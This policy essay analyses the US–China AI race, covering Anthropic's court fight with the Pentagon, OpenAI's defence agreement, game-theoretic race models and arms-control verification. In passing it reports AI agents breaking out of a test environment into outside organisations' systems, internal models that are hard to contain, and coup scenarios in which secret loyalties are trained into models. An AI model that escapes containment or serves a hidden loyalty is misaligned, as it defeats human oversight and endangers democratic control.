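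On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage their products. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defence, to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Claude as too dangerous to use while also implying that the department could not do without it.

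Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, allowing six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors "any commercial activity" with the company, even outside defence. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

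Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The laws define a supply-chain risk similarly, but the one at issue in California refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the one at issue in Washington refers to sabotage by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. The department had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company cannot see, change or stop a model once it is running on military systems. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier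 than other companies' models.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had given such incidents little weight. In one, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and in another, Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the use.

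Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading is more natural, since a saboteur hides his actions and Anthropic had put its limits in a contract. But the statute also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which gives the majority some support.

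The government's better argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a supplier of critical technology should not reserve control over its lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) makes this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Commanders do need to know before a battle what their software will refuse to do, but the department could have met that need by choosing another supplier, as Lin agreed it was free to do.

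Both rulings stand for now, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*) but cannot enforce the wider ban. In September the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials backed the request a week later, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to the request (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

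### OpenAI's agreement and the limits of command

OpenAI agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks on the day Trump expelled Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists three contractual restrictions, which on paper is more than Anthropic had insisted on. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions.

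Kara (2026), in *OpenAI-DoW Deal*, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI differ in who enforces the limits. Anthropic's bans applied even to uses that the government considered lawful. OpenAI's agreement relies on American law and the department's own supervision, with OpenAI engineers on site. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". OpenAI says companies should inform decisions about military AI but leave many of the most important ones to the democratic process, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Until Congress passes such laws, a wide range of uses can count as lawful.

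The department got a frontier model on terms it could accept because it had a choice of suppliers. If four developers could each meet a demand, and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16, compared with half the time for a single developer. Real refusals are less independent. Employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Still, a government's control over its AI industry should weaken if one company pulls far ahead of the others, which is also when the government would most want to control that company.

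Washington never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic, so nobody knows whether compulsion would have worked. American precedents are mixed. Carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft in 1942, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority for his seizure of the steel mills, which he had ordered to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A government that seized an AI developer would get the weights and any chips the company owned. It could run the existing models, but it would need the researchers to stay in order to develop better ones.

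### China: the party and its firms

Chinese officials have more ways to give companies orders. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, civilian and military organisations are meant to share research, technology and facilities. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and has headed the commission in charge of it since 2017. It lets private companies and universities compete for military work that state arms makers used to dominate. The Pentagon also buys from commercial companies, so the two countries differ more in what happens to a firm that refuses. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work, and a Chinese developer that sued the defence minister would be unlikely to win.

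The Communist Party also has influence inside the firms. Many have party committees, and state investors have taken stakes of about 1 per cent that come with a board seat in subsidiaries of some internet companies. In November 2020, soon after Jack Ma criticised regulators in a speech, they halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he founded, two days before trading was due to begin.

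Segal considers the stability of this relationship one of China's advantages, but it has not always been stable. The campaign that began with Ant wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. Fear of another campaign may discourage the risk-taking that frontier research requires.

Chinese AI companies and the Communist Party still have different interests. Developers want Nvidia's chips, which are the best, while Beijing wants them to buy Huawei's. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the government's AI Plus plan does not mention it, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Beijing also has not concentrated the country's compute in one project, which a state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

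The seventh premise is therefore closer to the truth in China than in the United States. But in both countries, officials have found it much easier to stop a company than to make it produce what they want.

### Models that only their makers can use

A government also has trouble commanding AI models it does not know about. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future frontier models internal. This would keep the models from criminals, but Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

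Officials learn about such models largely from the companies. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before letting outsiders use it in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about the weaknesses in internet cryptography before telling the public. The review process the government created in June applies before a model's release, so a model that a company keeps internal might never go through it.

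Foreign governments know even less. Chinese developers can't test or distil a model they can't access. This protects the American lead, but it leaves Beijing to guess how large that lead is. If Beijing overestimates it, it may see a reason for sabotage that doesn't exist.

A company could use such a model to trade shares, find flaws in other people's software or plan a political campaign before citizens or other outsiders knew that an AI could do these things well. Employees who talk to journalists are among the few checks on this.

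### How developers use the race in lobbying

Companies have their own reasons to tell governments that the country must win the AI race. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces this argument through a decade of lobbying. Citing *The New Yorker*, it reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

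Other companies used the argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran similar advertisements in 2025 and opposed separate laws in each state. OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

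Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about how America can win the AI race, and each favors a policy that also serves its own interests. Nvidia argues for selling American chips to the world, while Anthropic argues for withholding them from China, which also holds back developers that undercut Anthropic's prices.

That should make governments suspicious of the advice, but it does not show that the race is imaginary. Developers say the danger is real. OpenAI told the White House that American AI built on democratic principles must prevail over authoritarian AI built under the Communist Party, and Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Xi's call to "win superiority" gives them some support. Amodei has also asked for rules that would slow his own company down, which is hard to explain if his warnings are just a sales pitch. Transformer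 accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger. It discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, though it criticises Anthropic along with the other companies.

The lobbyists' weakest claim is that the Chinese government is also racing to build AGI. In its latest five-year plan, the government says only that it will explore paths to general AI, and Chinese officials compare AI to electricity more often than to a decisive weapon. Chinese developers could still reach AGI without a government plan, but the United States would then be competing with a few companies short of chips rather than with a national crash programme.

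### Power in a few hands

A country could dominate the world while most of its citizens had no say. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could let a handful of people seize power, even in a democracy. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed many helpers, who could refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days.

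Suppose a plot needs *n* people, and each would refuse or expose it with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that everyone goes along is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* is 5 per cent, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting past this obstacle. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is 60 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much protection a society gets when a plot needs many people.

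Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to remove that protection. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. An engineer could train a secret loyalty into a model, and the loyalty would remain when the army and other agencies adopted the model. A company's leaders could keep the best model to themselves and use it for hacking and strategy. Segal similarly fears that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

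The two uses that Anthropic refused are directly relevant to this danger because autonomous weapons replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and automated surveillance replaces the many officers needed to watch a population. Hegseth also had a point when he objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding what the armed forces may do. A company that can withhold AI from an elected government is itself a small group with a great deal of power, and its next leaders may use that power with worse motives.

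Stronger public oversight would address both worries. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) offers government oversight bodies $5 million in training, support and credits for OpenAI products, and describes planned tools for reconstructing how AI affected an official decision. Inspectors will need such tools, but $5 million is tiny compared with government spending on military AI, and the programme does not cover what OpenAI does with its own unreleased models.

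In China a small group already has the final say, so an AI lead would strengthen the party's leaders first. The United States still has courts that can rule against a president, as Judge Lin did, and several developers with models of similar quality, so a faction that captured one developer would still face the others. That protection would fail if one company automated its research and left the rest far behind. A country would need the same kind of lead to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, so the AI most able to make a country dominant would also be the easiest for a few people to use against that country.

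## Collective action: when rivals can agree to reduce the danger of conflict

Someone who accepts all seven premises of the dominance thesis might still prefer an agreement to a race, because a war, or an AI that nobody controls, would hurt the winner too. A collective action problem makes such an agreement difficult, because all the rivals would gain from joint restraint, but each has reason to defect or to fear that the others will.

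### How a race can lead to war

A state that arms purely to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, and if they arm in response, nobody ends up safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell which of the two a state is preparing for. AI makes this very hard to tell. The same model can find flaws in a country's own software so engineers can repair them, or in a rival's so hackers can exploit them, and the data centre looks the same from outside either way.

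The security dilemma explains why rivals arm, but not why one of them would start a war that both expect to be ruinous. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, offered an explanation in a 1995 article. Two states that know their relative strength can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a rising state can't credibly promise to respect the settlement once it is stronger, even if it means to. The declining state may therefore attack before its rival grows stronger.

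Suppose the two are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state would win today with a probability of 70 per cent, so fighting is worth 60 to it. In five years its chance will be 30 per cent. The rising state could then expect 60 from a war, so it would never concede more than 40. If what happens in the meantime counts for little, the declining state does better to fight now, although both would prefer a binding promise to split the prize 70 to 30. In general, preventive war pays if

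(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *V* > *c*₁ + *c*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the declining state's chances of winning now and later, *V* is the value of the prize, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of war.

A breakthrough in AI could quickly make the left side large, but nuclear weapons make the right side enormous, and Fearon doubts that AI will change that. In his 2025 essay for Perry World House, he compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by running a risk of escalation. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Even if AI produced a perfect missile defence, a nuclear state could still smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. So a state that falls behind in AI has less to fear than the dominance thesis suggests,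 and less reason to strike first.

Leaders may nevertheless believe the thesis and act on it. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, recalls that strategic desperation helped lead Japan into its disastrous war of 1941. Fearon's reassurance also applies less well to sabotage than to invasion, because a cyberattack on a data centre would do far less damage than a nuclear war, and the attacker may hope to stay anonymous. Mueller adds that China may not want to attack, because it could let the Americans reach advanced AI first, steal what it can and put the technology to better use.

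Such fears could most easily start a war over Taiwan. The island's factories make most of the world's advanced processors, and the strait between it and mainland China is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, but the factories raise the stakes for both China and the United States. Without them, American compute would almost stop growing. China would lose less, because export controls already keep it from buying the best AI chips that TSMC makes. The controls have weakened the "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwanese chips.

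Invading Taiwan would be a poor way to get its chip factories. They depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable its equipment remotely. Destroying the factories would not remove the American lead either, since chips already in data centres would keep working. But a government convinced that the next few years of chips would make its rival unbeatable would have a reason to attack before then, which is what makes Fearon's declining state dangerous. The new plants in Arizona will gradually make Taiwan less critical, though they may also make Americans less willing to defend it.

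### A game of racing and holding back

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when restraint is possible. Two powers each choose to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. But if either races, a disaster occurs with probability *d*, and both get −100 instead.

A lone racer can expect

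10 × (1 − *d*) − 100 × *d* = 10 − 110*d*

If both sides hold back, each gets 5, so racing against a restrained rival is the better choice only if *d* is below 5/110, or about 4.5 per cent. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back.

Above 4.5 per cent it becomes a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may leave to chase a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. Neither power now wants to race against a rival that holds back, so trust is enough to sustain restraint. The trust has to be strong when the danger is only just above the threshold. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is the better choice when

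*q* > 3(1 − *d*) / (107*d* − 2)

This requires 85 per cent confidence in the rival if *d* is 5 per cent, 64 per cent if *d* is 6 per cent, and 31 per cent if *d* is 10 per cent.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two executives whose preferences fit a stag hunt. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

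Trust matters in this game because a power gains nothing by holding back alone. If its rival races, disaster is equally likely whether or not it joins in, so racing is better however high *d* is. That changes if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the probability of disaster is *d* with one racer and 2*d* with two. If the rival races, the expected payoff is then 3 − 206*d* from racing and −100*d* from holding back, so racing is better only if *d* is below 3/106, or about 2.8 per cent.

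| Expected payoff | *d* = 2% | *d* = 3% | *d* = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lone racer | 7.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Rival of a lone racer | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Both race, danger stays at *d* | 0.9 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Both race, danger doubles to 2*d* | −1.1 | −3.2 | −9.4 |

When the second racer doubles the danger, racing is still the best choice below 2.8 per cent, whatever the rival does. Between 2.8 and 4.5 per cent, the game is chicken, in which each power wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. Each therefore has a reason to be the first to commit to racing, for example by announcing that it will never slow down. Above 4.5 per cent, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so neither side needs to trust the other.

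Whether a rival will hold back depends largely on whether its own restraint would make the world safer. If any laboratory that cuts corners could cause an accident, a second racer adds to the danger. If the danger comes only from the most advanced system, the rival that is behind adds little to it and has little reason to stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

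### What published models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

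If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same level of safety and the probability of disaster is

1 − *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. Armstrong and his co-authors also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

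| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race is also safer when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that cuts corners risks spoiling a victory it would have won anyway. When everyone knows each team's capabilities, the leader has to cut corners to stay in front unless it is well ahead.

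*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. In the basic game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two states' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. "Wonder weapons" from an AI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, AI with the wrong aims and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These conditions mainly favor cooperation to stop that spread.

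The two models reach different conclusions about whether a shared danger can produce restraint because they give the players different choices. Armstrong's teams can't leave the race, make a deal or respond to what a rival does. They decide only how careful to be, and a team with full enmity never prefers losing to risking disaster. Root's states can choose to cooperate, so a danger that threatens both gives them a reason to do so. Root's assumption is more realistic for governments, which can stop a project or negotiate. Armstrong's model better describes companies or states that have already ruled out stopping.

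Repetition need not make things worse, as it does in Root's model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. Let *x* be the chance that a country at the normal pace still beats one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

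(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, like the stag hunt, if *c* is larger. When the countries choose again and again, each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other cheats. That threat works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady progress pays well in the meantime. Near the finish, a cheat might win before any punishment begins.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also challenges Armstrong's finding about information. It finds that when rivals reveal their capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart but cut more corners if they are close. The economists Fudenberg and Koh study a different kind of information, whether a rival has stopped. In their model, two firms keep developing until the next step would raise their profits by less than it raises the risk of losing everything. If each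 firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes them only up to a definite limit. If they find out slowly, the first to stop loses ground for a long time, and both can end up racing until disaster because neither gains by stopping alone.

Faster detection has a drawback, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that the other is rational and would ever stop. With little trust both race to ruin, with a lot of trust rational firms almost always stop, and with moderate trust either result is possible. Rivals who want to hold each other to an agreement therefore need quick proof that the other side is complying more than they need a full account of how good its models are.

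### What an agreement needs

In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an American–Chinese agreement on AI arms control. The two governments would first need a similar view of the danger. If one puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent, the first wants to race. The second would have to convince the first that the risk is higher, because reassurance about the second's good intentions would not help.

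Beliefs about the prize matter just as much. If a lone racer in the game above gets 100 instead of 10, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice until the chance of disaster reaches 47.5 per cent, rather than 4.5 per cent. The more firmly governments believe that AI brings dominance, the more danger they will accept. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what advanced AI will do for its power, though he admits that companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to do so.

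Verification is more practical for chips than for software. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the Perry World House collection that a chip can do only a limited number of operations a second. Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can calculate the most computing it could have done in a month, and ask the operator to account for it. Brundage calls the unexplained part "dark compute". It would have to be small, because even a small share of a large data centre's capacity can train a substantial model. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do about 10²⁶ operations in a month, and 6 per cent of that is enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens.

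Inspectors would also need to know that no other data centres exist. Big ones are hard to hide, but nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have brought into China, so even the initial count of chips would be uncertain. Any fixed limit on the computing power used for training would become less effective as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at their recent pace, a training run within the limit in two years could match one that takes eight times the limit today. Inspectors also could not rule out that someone had kept a copy of a model's weights.

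A model's purpose is the hardest thing to check. The arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. A nuclear inspector can visit a power station without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft. To confirm that a model has no military use, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data, and whether and how the armed forces use it, which would reveal the secrets the country most wants to protect.

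Brundage is more hopeful, partly because he has a different target in mind. A limit on the size of frontier training runs mainly requires counting chips and recording how their owners use them. A ban on military uses requires knowing what purpose the chips serve, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection is strong there. They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly separate, for example by running it on special hardware or marking it with a digital watermark. They point out that by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union kept long-range missiles in underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. But a cheat could leave off a watermark more easily than it could disguise a missile silo.

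Secret progress inside companies creates another gap, because an agreement that covered only released models would miss the most important ones. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk disaster only when their capabilities get ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady speed. The firms race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

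Even in the restrained outcome, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait for its rival or for safety research. The leader loses some or all of its lead by waiting, so a government that values its lead above everything else will not wait.

Enforcement needs penalties that take effect before a cheater benefits. Automated research would make this harder, since a cheater might make years of progress within months. Brundage suggests escalating responses, from cutting off chip supplies or disabling chips remotely to tariffs, embargoes and finally the threat of force. China would be unlikely to accept chips that the United States could disable unless it had comparable leverage in return. Rare earths give it such leverage. Trade threats like these are easier to believe than threats to bomb data centres, which Mazarr does not find credible. Mueller adds that rewards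 work best when they continue only as long as the recipient complies.

### Concentration and the number of parties

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups cooperate more easily than large ones. If something that benefits everyone is worth *V* to the group as a whole, and providing it costs one member *C*, a member who receives a share *f* of the benefit will pay for it alone when

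*f* × *V* > *C*

Suppose a safety measure is worth 1,000 to the group and costs 200. With two equal members, each gains 500, so either would pay for it alone. With ten, each gains only 100, so each waits for someone else to pay. Members of a small group can also see more easily who is not contributing.

Restraint in AI is harder to provide than the good in Olson's example, and the number of parties matters even more, because one reckless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, there is an 81 per cent chance that two parties will both keep theirs, but only a 35 per cent chance that ten parties all will.

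The concentration of AI compute in a few countries makes dominance more tempting, because a country with most of the chips can hope to win. But it also means that fewer governments have to agree. The United States and China together have the great majority of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could help enforce the agreement through the machines, materials, memory and chips they supply.

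Concentration among companies could help in a similar way. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. Mergers can reduce the danger in some conditions. Armstrong and colleagues also favour merging teams, although in their model extra teams sometimes lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. But a single company that controlled the best AI could threaten its own country's democracy, a risk these models mostly leave out.

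The size of the gap between the leaders matters as well as their number. In Armstrong's model with public information, a leader is more careful the further ahead it is. By Fearon's logic, a leader that is about to pull far ahead gives its rival more reason to attack. An overwhelming lead might therefore make an accident less likely but war more likely, while two roughly equal powers would face a higher risk of an accident and a lower risk of war. Vaynman and Volpe observe that cartels work best when their members have similar interests and capabilities, which suggests that equal powers would also find it easier to agree.

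The number of parties with advanced AI will probably grow, because open-weight models are spreading and the compute needed to repeat an old result keeps falling. What only a few companies can do today may be within reach of many governments, and later of criminals. Fearon expects biological and chemical weapons in the hands of small groups to be a greater danger than conquest by an AI superpower. He sees a possible common interest between rivals in preventing this, like the one that led Washington and Moscow to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons. But an AI that helps design a pathogen can also help design a vaccine, so rival governments would have to restrict something their own scientists and companies want to use.

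## Lead or agreement: how the two are weighed

Whether rivals should restrict AI depends on how they weigh a lead in the technology against an agreement to limit it. Some people want their country to win first and then negotiate from strength. Others want limits in place before anyone can dominate, and still others want rivals to cooperate narrowly while they continue to compete. A few deny that there is a race to win.

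### Win first and negotiate from strength

The Trump administration puts winning the AI race ahead of reaching an agreement. Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, has warned that pausing AI development for safety could leave America "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position assumes that losing to China would be worse than the accidents that haste may cause, and that China will concede more the further it falls behind.

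The Cold War gives the second assumption little support. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, but the two countries didn't agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. A country that is behind tends to think that agreeing to stop would keep it behind. In September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to American containment. They think Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

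Supporters of winning first can point to a later case. In 1983 NATO began placing new missiles in western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Four years later Moscow signed a treaty abolishing that whole class of missiles. Strength probably helped, though so did a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. China has also kept talking under pressure, and agreed to several AI measures in autumn 2026 while Washington was tightening its chip controls. But China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to them, so we can't infer what it would concede on something that mattered.

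### Limits before anyone can dominate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the title suggests, they think nobody would benefit from building it first. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, also sees a threat to human survival. He writes in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, that nobody is willing to stop alone and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

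People who are less worried about extinction can still favour early limits. A country that already has a decisive advantage has little reason to give it up, so the best time to agree is while nobody knows who will win. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a country, being dominated −100, and a binding agreement 10. If *p* is its chance of winning, it should sign when

10 > 100 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*)

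which means when *p* is below 55 per cent. The United States, with about seven times China's compute, probably rates its chances higher than that. A shared danger makes signing more attractive. If the race also has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster as bad as being dominated, the threshold rises to 61 per cent. If the disaster would be ten times as bad, even a country certain of winning should sign. The numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement between Trump and Yudkowsky is about how likely such a disaster is and how bad it would be.

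The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 set a precedent for agreeing early by banning nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed one there. However, neither superpower much wanted them in orbit, since missiles on land and in submarines worked better, whereas every major power wants advanced AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objects that Washington and Beijing do not even agree on which AI risks are most serious. Supporters of early limits can answer that governments should at least start developing ways to verify them now, because that will take years and a crisis may not leave time.

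### Narrow cooperation between rivals

*The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust wherever a measure serves each side's own interests. For example, an AI model that helps terrorists make a pathogen threatens both countries, whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. Singer proposes a series of small agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing verification tools.

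In technical exchanges, American and Chinese specialists could compare how they test large numbers of models and how they stop a model from escaping its test environment. They would withhold their specific methods for provoking dangerous behaviour, since a rival could learn from them. American experts could also explain in broad terms how they decided who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos.

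Singer's main example is a 2026 accident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into the internal systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. If something similar happened to a Chinese company, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

AI may advance too quickly for small steps to keep up. If automated research made progress ten times faster, two governments that met every two months would have to discuss what would previously have been 20 months of progress at each meeting. Singer accepts that an agreement limited to today's common ground could soon be obsolete, but replies that each step builds tools and understanding that make larger commitments credible. That is plausible, but governments may also use the talks to look responsible while they race.

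Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, combines narrow cooperation with a determined effort to stay ahead. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls technology the central front in the rivalry with China and sets out how America could gain the advantage. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the Biden policy as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition". Narrow cooperation appeals to people like Sullivan because they can pursue it without giving up a lead.

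### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race, both as a description and as a policy. They point out that the space race ended on the Moon, but AI has no finish line. The only lasting way to win would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who have this in mind should say so openly.

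They also argue that when a leader speeds up, its rivals do too. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with its own version, R1, four months later. Talking about AI as a race can also help start one by worsening the security dilemma.

Arbel and Tokson consider an American lead in AI worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other global industry. They argue that governments should therefore weigh it against the harms, as they do with medicines or cars. They also think racing pushes armies to delegate too much to AI. Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

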